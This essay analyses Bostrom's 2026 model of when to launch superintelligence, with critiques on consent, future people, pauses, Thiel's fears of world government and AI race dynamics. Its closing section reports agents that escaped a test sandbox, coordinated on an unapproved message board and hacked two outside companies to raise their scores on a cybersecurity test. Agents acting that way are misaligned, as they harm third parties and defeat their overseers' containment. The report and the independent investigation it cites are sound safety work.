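Bostrom estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that superintelligence would find ways to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people of that age die each year. Someone who faced that death rate for life would live about 1,400 (1/0.0007) more years on average.

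If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

In this calculation, launching superintelligence with a 97% risk of killing everyone immediately would still raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42. When a reader objected, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the calculation makes such a risk acceptable, because it shows only that average life expectancy would rise. The calculation also compares launching today with never launching, and hardly anyone facing a 97% risk would launch today if waiting could reduce it.

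The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good. A gain of ten years, about what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected from rapid AI progress, would put the limit at 20%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in 20 did, the average would still rise to 108 years and the limit would be 63%, but the other 19 would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

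### How long to wait

A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows how it works. Let m be the background hazard, which here is the chance per year that a person dies before the launch. Let p be the risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety research makes this risk fall at a rate k. Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by about k × p. It also costs about m × (1 − p), because some of the people who would have benefited die first. The best time to launch is when the gain has shrunk to equal the cost:

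kp = m(1 − p), or p = m/(m + k).

An average of 40 more years of life corresponds to a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If k, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from launching, is 10% a year, people should launch when that risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20%. Suppose the risk is 50% today. Another year of safety work removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while the delay lowers a person's chance of living to benefit from a successful launch by about 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk has fallen to 20%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about 2 points.

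Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live while they wait. This lowers the threshold slightly, to (m − m₁)/(m + k), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. In the same example, he gets a wait of 9.4 years. By his formula, an immediate launch would give people an expected 700 years of life and the delayed launch about 910, even though a fifth of those now alive would die before the launch.

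The table gives some of his results for length of life alone.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
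| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4. A reader of Bostrom's post spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Someone who accepts the median AI researcher's 5% estimate of the risk, and expects it to fall by 10% a year, should want to launch as soon as possible. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should want to wait more than nine years, longer than many proposed pauses. The paper therefore supports accelerationists only if they think the risk is fairly low, or expect safety research to do very little to reduce it.

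Pessimism about safety research favours speed, because there is no reason to wait if the research doesn't reduce the risk. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, since the deaths during a delay would outweigh the added safety. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the safety work is soon finished. The waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but useful.

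Nobody has measured k, and plausible values can lead to very different launch dates. With a starting risk of 50%, the best choice under the simplified formula is to launch now if k is 2% a year and to wait seven and a half years if it is 20%.

The model probably overestimates the harm of waiting, because it assumes that people die at a constant rate. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day are about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. An average of 40 more years of life is reasonable, but most of the deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. If the death rate among people now alive averages about 1% a year over the next two decades, the simplified formula gives a threshold of 9% and a wait of 17 years.

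### The same formula for humanity as a whole

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can use the simplified formula by setting m to the chance per year that something other than AI causes extinction, since ordinary deaths don't end humanity. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the figure used in the Stern Review, the threshold falls to about 1% and the wait rises to 39 years.

| What waiting costs | m per year | Launch when the risk is | Wait from a 50% risk |
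|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Chance of extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Unused resources in space | One billionth | One in 100 million | 177 years |

The person-affecting and impersonal answers thus come from the same rule. Bostrom credits an earlier version of it to Binder, who in 2021 published a simple model that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk of continuing without it. Binder found that the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing at the same proportional rate as the background hazard is reducing humanity's chance of survival.

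Binder also noted that a government would accept a launch risk of 9% if it saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government might launch straight away, even though humanity would have done better to wait.

The last row of the table uses the loss from delay in Bostrom's 2003 argument, which could justify a delay of 10 million years. But nobody would need to wait that long if safety research kept cutting the risk by a tenth every year, since the risk would fall to one in 100 million within two centuries. A very long future justifies insisting on a very low risk, and the length of the wait then depends mostly on how long safety research can keep up its pace. If researchers ran out of ideas when the risk was still 5%, launching would be the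 best choice under the formula, because further waiting would no longer reduce the risk.

Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with his earlier position. In 2003 he already thought that someone who counted only present people would have to balance safety against speed. In 2026 he switched to the calculation for present people and left the impersonal analysis for future work, which he says "might never get done".

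### Discounting, better lives and priority for the worse off

Bostrom then adds other things people might care about. The table gives two results for each of four versions of the model: the highest risk worth taking if the choice is to launch now or never, and how long it is best to wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| What counts | Highest risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
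| Length of life | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Length of life, discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less as life gets longer | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the limit on acceptable risk. At 3% a year, a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is therefore worth less than twice the shorter one, so people should never accept a 50% risk of losing what they have unless they expect safety research to reduce that risk.

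If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, people have another reason to hurry. A higher discount rate can then shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. In the same example, if life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

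However good the future might be, it can't justify every risk. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is always worthwhile if the risk is above 34%. When the potential benefits are enormous, the chance of surviving to receive them matters most, and launching too early reduces that chance.

In the last row of the table, a person's second century is worth less to them than the first. Bostrom takes the rate of decline, which is fairly mild, from health care studies of how people value extra years of life. Someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately in order to double the discounted value of their remaining life. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they should want a later launch than the table suggests.

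The best date also differs from person to person. By the simplified formula, someone with about ten years left to live should accept a risk of 50% now, while someone with 60 years left should wait more than 12 years, until the risk has fallen to 14%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose. Bostrom infers that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than one that weighs everyone equally. This assumes that the benefits would reach the poor, which depends on who controls the technology.

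Bostrom considers the objection that anyone who has reached about 70 has already had a full life. On that view, the young have the stronger claim, since an early launch might keep them from reaching that age. He answers that people may tire of illness and loneliness rather than of life. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most one month of their next year in exchange for excellent health. Some old people might still prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out that the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

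### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects the risk to fall quickly just after the system is built, then more slowly once researchers have solved the easier problems.

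In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years therefore cuts the risk almost in half, but another year hardly changes it. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when the system arrives and 20% after 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch. The best pause is under four months if the risk starts at 5%, and five years if it starts at 95%.

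Bostrom then also lets people choose how quickly to build the system. In the same scenario, they should build it immediately if they can, then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years sooner, at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by careful deployment.

The advice to hurry is much less secure than the advice to pause. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, 72% of people now alive could expect to survive the wait and the launch if developers hurried, compared with 68% if they didn't. At a death rate of 1%, closer to the real one, the figures are 73% and 75%, so hurrying would cost lives. (Bostrom also discounts the future by 3% a year, which favours hurrying in either case.)

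Hurrying also helps only if the pause happens. If developers built the system at once and competition then forced them to launch it without pausing, the risk would be 50%. Bostrom describes the leading developer's advantage over its rivals as a few months, which may be too short for a 1.3-year pause. An accelerationist who cites him in support of speed also needs a plan for pausing before launch.

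Bostrom makes the pause more flexible by adding safety tests. The longer a system keeps failing them, the longer people should wait. In the five-year scenario, if people begin with no idea how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years because good results let people launch early. In both cases the outcome is better than with a fixed date, but only if whoever is in charge would act on a bad result. Koh and Sanguanmoo also found that their adjustable speed limits did better than fixed ones.

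Gan studies a plan in which the developer first uses all its computing power for safety research, then carries out the development it had originally planned. Because its computing power keeps growing, after a year's delay that development takes only an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it can use the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep both the monthly danger and the total delay within set limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

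Gan's model favours early safety work partly because it treats AI as dangerous before the strongest systems arrive, while Bostrom's places all the danger at launch. They also differ on how much early research helps later. Bostrom expects safety research on weaker systems to be weak or to go out of date, and if so, Gan's plan requires more productive safety research. Studies of whether today's safety methods still work on much stronger models would help show whether an early or a late pause is better.

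### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. Governments and companies would have to use imperfect means to delay a launch, and he lists over a dozen ways this could go wrong.

- Campaigning for a pause could do harm even if none follows. It might draw governments' attention to the military value of AI, or lead some campaigners to violence. AI companies might respond by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside. If no catastrophe came, people would be less likely to believe later warnings.
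- A badly designed pause might burden useful products with paperwork while dangerous work continued in secret, in less careful countries or in the military. Countries that had signed an agreement might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to try again when it would help.
- A pause that everyone obeyed could cause a recession, leave the world exposed to other dangers for longer, or require a system of control that made governments more totalitarian. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. Or the pause might never end.

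Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these. A reader of his post complained that several of them describe a pause that fails, so they are weak arguments against one that succeeds. That is true, but someone who proposes a pause can't guarantee that it will succeed. Neither can someone who proposes speeding up, which could also provoke a military race or a public backlash. Bostrom doesn't draw up a similar list for speeding up. He mentions that a failed campaign for a pause might still win more money for safety research.

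Bostrom worries that a pause might never end, partly because those in charge of a launch might decide each year that next year would be better, just as people who have resolved to swim often put off getting into cold water. His own model doesn't have this problem, though another reader thought it would give the same delay every time someone ran it. The remaining delay gets shorter because the risk falls during the wait. In the nine-year example, the risk is down to about 34% after four years, and the formula then gives a delay of five more.

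The dangers of a pause also depend on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer, but would carry more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would close those loopholes, but would be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

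### Consent and people not yet born

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper shocking. He objects, among other things, that it never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

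When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that someone can work out what a choice would do for people without saying who should make it. He also expects that the decision probably won't come from a morally ideal process. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand, since even a surgeon who is sure that an operation would help needs the patient's permission.

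Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks an average person would say no to even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people do accept some risk of death for much smaller benefits, such as when they drive. But he is right that the model counts the length and quality of life but leaves out other things that matter to people, such as what happens after they die.

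The omission of future people bothers him most, because Bostrom did so much to persuade others to care about them. Several readers of Bostrom's post also objected to the omission. One argued that any earlier generation who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but thinks it may deserve some influence alongside other moral views, like one party in a parliament. He added that governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now, so his longtermist papers were even further from ordinary politics than this one.

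Even a little concern for future people makes the optimal wait much longer. Another reader recalculated the model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%. Near its peak, life expectancy changes slowly with the launch date, so present people lose relatively little by waiting until the launch is much safer for everyone else.

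Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out. If critics call the paper reckless, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view, while people who want to go faster can still quote its conclusions. Bostrom agreed that it is plausible people will quote it this way, and said the same has happened to much of his other work. He does name the person-affecting view in his abstract, but only after stating without qualification that superintelligence is like surgery, not Russian roulette, so readers are likely to remember the comparison without the assumption behind it.

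### Killing most people to benefit a few

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. One reader of Bostrom's post applied this to an offer to kill 97% of people for certain and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. In the simplest version of the model, this offer is exactly as good as a gamble with a 3% chance that everyone lives that long and a 97% chance that everyone dies. Nearly everyone would find the offer monstrous, but the gamble seems even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because with the offer the surviving 3% could rebuild.

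Bostrom replied that his later models are more cautious than the simplest one, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. He also pointed out that many people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. The reader admitted overlooking inequality, but still thought the argument failed.

Developers would be launching the system themselves, knowing the risk, which weakens the distinction between killing and allowing progress. Inequality is a reason to judge the two cases differently, but it can't make the gamble acceptable by itself. The objection also applies to risks much lower than 97%. A launch at the 20% threshold would kill 1.6 billion people on average, and a plan to kill that many for certain would horrify people no matter how long the survivors lived.

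### Longer lives without superintelligence

The paper's case for urgency rests mostly on the assumption that people will keep dying at the present rate until the launch. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people could wait longer. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the starting risk is 80% and the discount rate is 1.5%, the best pause is 22 years.

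Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, because most of them would still be alive by then. He estimates that waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

A reader objected that Bostrom never says how likely this is, although it could change his conclusion more than almost anything else he considers. Bostrom replied, without giving a number, that progress against ageing has been slow so far but that AI might speed it up before becoming superintelligent. He considers this another reason for any pause to come late. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also expected only modest gains in life expectancy if AI progress is slow.

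An accelerationist who cares only about people now alive therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing, since it would help those people whether or not superintelligence turns out well. It would also bring the accelerationist's view of AI closer to that of longtermists. As fewer people died of old age, the background hazard would consist mainly of accidents and catastrophes such as nuclear war. Bostrom wrote that if people could become safe as individuals and as a civilization, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

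## Thiel's fear of world government and the fear of a rival

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes a permanent system of control that makes governments more totalitarian. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, considers this the main danger. He thinks people frightened of extinction might accept a world government strong enough to stop technology, and that such a government would itself be a catastrophe.

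Thiel calls this government, or its ruler, the Antichrist, after the figure in Christian prophecy who rules the world shortly before it ends. He explained the idea in an October 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now*, and in four lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes the lectures from recordings.

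### How fear could produce a world state

Thiel begins with two stories from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic man takes over the world. He thinks neither writer gave a convincing reason for people to submit, but that there was one after 1945, because nuclear weapons made the end of the world easy to imagine. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Thiel said the Antichrist would take power by talking "about existential risk nonstop."

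Without the religious language, his argument has three steps.

1. Fear of AI and other technologies could make people accept controls they would otherwise reject.
2. Anyone might develop dangerous AI, so the controls would work only if a government could "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
3. A world government with that power would have no outside rival to check it, and its citizens would have nowhere to go. Thiel compares it to an East Germany that nobody could escape.

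Nobody needs to believe in prophecy to accept these steps. Thiel defends the religious language as a way to avoid a false choice. In 1946 a propaganda film called *One World or None* presented global control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. In their First Things essay *Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Sam Wolfe prefer to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?" Both of those options are plainly bad, so people have a reason to look for a third.

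That is a fair point about how to ask the question, but the prophecy is not evidence for the answer. The prophecy also fits poorly with the idea of a permanent catastrophe, because in the Book of Daniel, as Thiel and Wolfe describe it, the last tyrant rules for three and a half years. Thiel also told the Hoover Institution that a world state might fail and that AI might destroy everyone anyway.

The religious language also makes compromise harder. Thiel called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) objects that if regulators serve the Antichrist, even unwittingly, nobody can debate the merits of a particular rule in good faith. Lichtenberg also points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel's business interests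 don't show that he is wrong, but it is awkward that Palantir sells technology a surveillance state could use.

### Stagnation and fights over shares

Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous but thinks a society with no growth would be even more dangerous. If the economy does not grow, one group can gain only what another loses, and he expects politics to become nastier and more authoritarian.

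If two groups share an income of 100 equally and the economy grows by 2% a year, their combined income reaches about 122 after a decade. One group could then have 65 and the other 57, so both would be better off. Without growth, the first group could reach 65 only if the second fell to 35.

The historical evidence for Thiel's theory is mixed. The Great Depression helped the Nazis win power in Germany, as the theory would predict. But Japan's economy grew quickly in the 1930s while the army was gaining control of its politics, and Japan has remained a peaceful democracy despite very slow growth since the early 1990s.

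*EA as Antichrist*, an EA Forum post that lays out Thiel's argument premise by premise, includes the claim that AI seems to be the only near-term source of technological growth. The argument needs a premise like this, because otherwise slowing AI would not make the economy stagnate. Even if the claim is true, existing models would stay in use during a pause, so Thiel's point applies better to a ban lasting generations. Rapid AI progress could also cause conflict over how the gains are divided, if most of them went to the people who owned the machines.

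### Lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe

Thiel says people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody is worried about the Antichrist. Neglect is a reason to study a danger, but it does not make the danger more likely. And longtermists have written about this danger for years. In 2002, Bostrom, whom Thiel accuses of arguing for world government, listed a global regime that permanently blocks technology as an existential risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord counts a "world in chains" as an existential catastrophe, as he does extinction. In such a world, civilization survives but can never escape a terrible form of rule.

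*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines how such a regime could last. Past totalitarian states softened when their leaders died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. Their citizens could also see that people in freer countries lived better. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with, and technology that greatly extended a dictator's life could remove the problem of succession. Caplan also warned that extreme pessimism about the environment could become an excuse for totalitarian rule, which is close to Thiel's argument.

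Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He put the chance at 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and at 0.1% if the number did not fall. On these figures, an AI treaty that made a single world government four percentage points more likely would add about one percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny. Someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction should still support the treaty if it reduced the other risks from AI by more than one point.

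Those other risks include the tyranny Buterin fears, in which a small elite uses AI to control a country. Thiel and the longtermists therefore agree that permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether it is more likely to result from attempts to control AI or from a failure to control it in time.

### What limits on AI would require

Thiel takes the idea of total surveillance partly from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagined a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city using ordinary materials. To prevent that, a government might have to watch everyone all the time, perhaps through cameras and microphones worn around people's necks. Bostrom offered this surveillance as an extreme illustration and acknowledged that it could help a tyrant.

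Controlling nuclear weapons has not required a world government, because the weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. International inspectors track those materials without monitoring every physicist's research. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections have failed in some places, including North Korea, but have not led to a world government.

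Rivals can also inspect each other without a higher authority. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah.

Biological weapons are a better example for Thiel. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The treaty had no inspectors, and inspections would have been difficult because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

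The most advanced AI is currently more like nuclear weapons in this respect. Developers train it on many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips should occasionally save a record of the model they were training, so that inspectors could compare the records from a sample of chips with what the developer had declared.

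Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden model, inspectors who check 500 at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one. They would have to visit data centres, but they would not need to read anyone's keystrokes. The method fails if the country has unregistered chips, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory.

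Thiel's claim becomes more accurate the longer a limit lasts. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by a factor of ten every 18 months, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years and ten in six. Inspectors would then have to watch small offices, and eventually homes. A two-year pause would not require the kind of surveillance he fears, but a permanent ban might, even if a shortage of chips slowed the improvement in algorithms.

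An accelerationist can answer that temporary powers tend to grow. Thiel gave the example of finance, telling his San Francisco audience that tax treaties, sanctions and the international payments network had made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". Those controls spread across borders without a world government. This supports his worry about where AI controls might lead, but weakens his claim that AI controls need a single state. An agreement that expired unless governments renewed it would address part of the worry.

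### The danger of falling behind

Thiel fears that cooperation between countries could lead to a world government. Another accelerationist argument is that countries would not cooperate, so if one slowed down, a more reckless or authoritarian one would take the lead. Someone can combine the two arguments by saying that a weak treaty would let cheats win and a strong one would create a tyranny. The combined argument overlooks treaties that rivals can enforce by inspecting each other.

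Aschenbrenner made the rival argument most fully in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays he published after leaving OpenAI. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons a few decades ahead of Iraq's quickly defeated one of the world's largest armies.

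He argued that if the Chinese government won such a race, AI and robots could keep it in power forever. He also fears lasting tyranny, but expects it to come from losing the race rather than from trying to stop the race.

Aschenbrenner thought American companies needed more than speed. He thought their security was so poor that China could steal their most important discoveries, which would make their lead worthless. He wanted them to guard their secrets, build data centres in the United States or allied countries, and eventually work within a government project. He wrote that a lead of two years instead of two months would let the United States use some of that time to work on safety.

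The fear of a rival depends on an early lead being decisive. RAND, a research organization, has modelled when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead in AGI into a lasting one, and warns that governments may overreact to leads that would soon disappear. A country that wrongly believes it could never catch up will accept far too much risk to avoid falling behind.

Governments can also be wrong about their rivals. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the American and German atomic programmes in 1942, when each side had reason to fear that the other would get the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the American project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it because of that evidence.

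### Why competitors race towards a bad bet

Companies face a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm may lose customers to less cautious rivals if it delays a model for extra testing, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over time.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms may race to AGI even when they expect to lose from it. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, the reason is that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race.

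For example, suppose AGI has a 20% chance of ruining everyone, at a cost to each firm of 100, and is otherwise worth 10 to the winner. If four equally matched firms compete, each can expect

0.8 × 10/4 − 0.2 × 100 = −18.

All four firms would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue has an expected payoff of −20, because it can still be ruined and can no longer win. If dropping out does not reduce the risk, the firm does better by staying in.

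In this example, a worse catastrophe wouldn't give a firm more reason to drop out. If each firm lost 200 in the catastrophe, staying in would be worth −38 and dropping out −40, so the difference would still be 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same result in a model of a race to deploy AGI first, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision.

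It cancels out only if a competitor's choice does not affect the risk. If the fourth firm's presence raised the risk from 20% to 22%, it would do slightly better by dropping out. If the loss were 200, a rise to 21% would be enough. "Someone else will build it anyway" is therefore a much better excuse for a small company than for the United States or China, whose choices greatly affect how fast everyone goes.

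Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals then slow down too. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect. In their model, adding more firms makes the race more dangerous by shifting resources from safety to speed, whereas in Polborn's earlier model the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless.

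### When rivals choose to slow down

Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. The firms race if the danger is low enough and keep to the threshold if it is high enough. In between, either outcome can last, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

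The firms prefer restraint only when the danger is high. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, while keeping to the threshold makes them grow by 4%. If being above the threshold carries a constant hazard of disaster, both firms do better by racing forever unless that hazard exceeds 6% a year. At 5% they would race, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be 39%. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they ignore almost all of the harm.

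The incentive to race also depends on how much worse off the loser would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the countries are evenly matched and both observe a moratorium, each can expect 1 − W/2. Suppose that breaking the moratorium guarantees victory but carries a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with 0. A country that breaks it can expect 0.85, so neither gains by breaking it if W is below 0.3.

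If losing means losing everything, as Aschenbrenner feared, W is 1 and the moratorium is worth only 0.5. A country would then break it even at a 49% risk of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this reasoning might lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Promises to share the benefits of AI and to leave the loser's government in place would lower W, if the loser could believe them.

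When one competitor slows down alone, it achieves less than a rule that binds all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three laboratories to the model of AI development described earlier. A common limit on the share of computing power they use to build stronger AI would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way. Requiring all three to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, but letting them race, lowers the risk only to 54%.

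Gan attributes most of the difference in risk between racing and keeping to the common limit to the contest for first place. But he chose the racing speed in advance and attributed to the contest whatever the other incentives in his model could not explain, so the model is not evidence that real laboratories move so fast because of rivalry.

### When a lead can buy safety

Bostrom's model gives a rough idea of how much a lead could reduce risk. In his five-year scenario, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts the risk from about 39% to 20%. A leader two months ahead of its rival could pause long enough to cut the risk to about 32%, and one four months ahead could cut it to about 27%.

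If the rival would launch with less care, the leader should therefore slow down, but not for longer than its lead. The rival argument is a reason against long pauses by one country alone, but it doesn't justify full speed for a country that is well ahead.

Using up the lead also does little good unless something stops the rival from launching a dangerous system later. The leader might share its safety methods, use its own AI for defence, or negotiate from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would offer China and other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules.

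In a race, a lead can disappear before anyone uses it to pause. A rival may steal the leader's work. The leader may also have domestic competitors only weeks behind, in which case a long national lead over China gives no single company time to pause. A leader that does not know how far ahead it is may also be afraid to stop.

Secrecy makes this last problem worse. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that breaks the understanding can build a larger lead before the other responds. Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, since none could get ahead, though he notes that foreign rivals would read them too. Aschenbrenner's plan to protect the lead depends on keeping discoveries secret. To slow down safely, countries would need to show each other how capable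 their AI is without revealing how they built it.

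## The 2026 dispute over pacing frontier AI

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways for countries to slow AI together. They called this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. By December the heads of several companies supported some form of pacing, President Trump had rejected it, and members of Congress were promoting rival bills.

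### The break-in and the letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one METR contractor, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the agents exchanged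 more than 70,000 messages.

The attack is the kind of behaviour that people who fear misalignment had predicted, in which an AI does harm to reach a harmless goal. It did little damage, and it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

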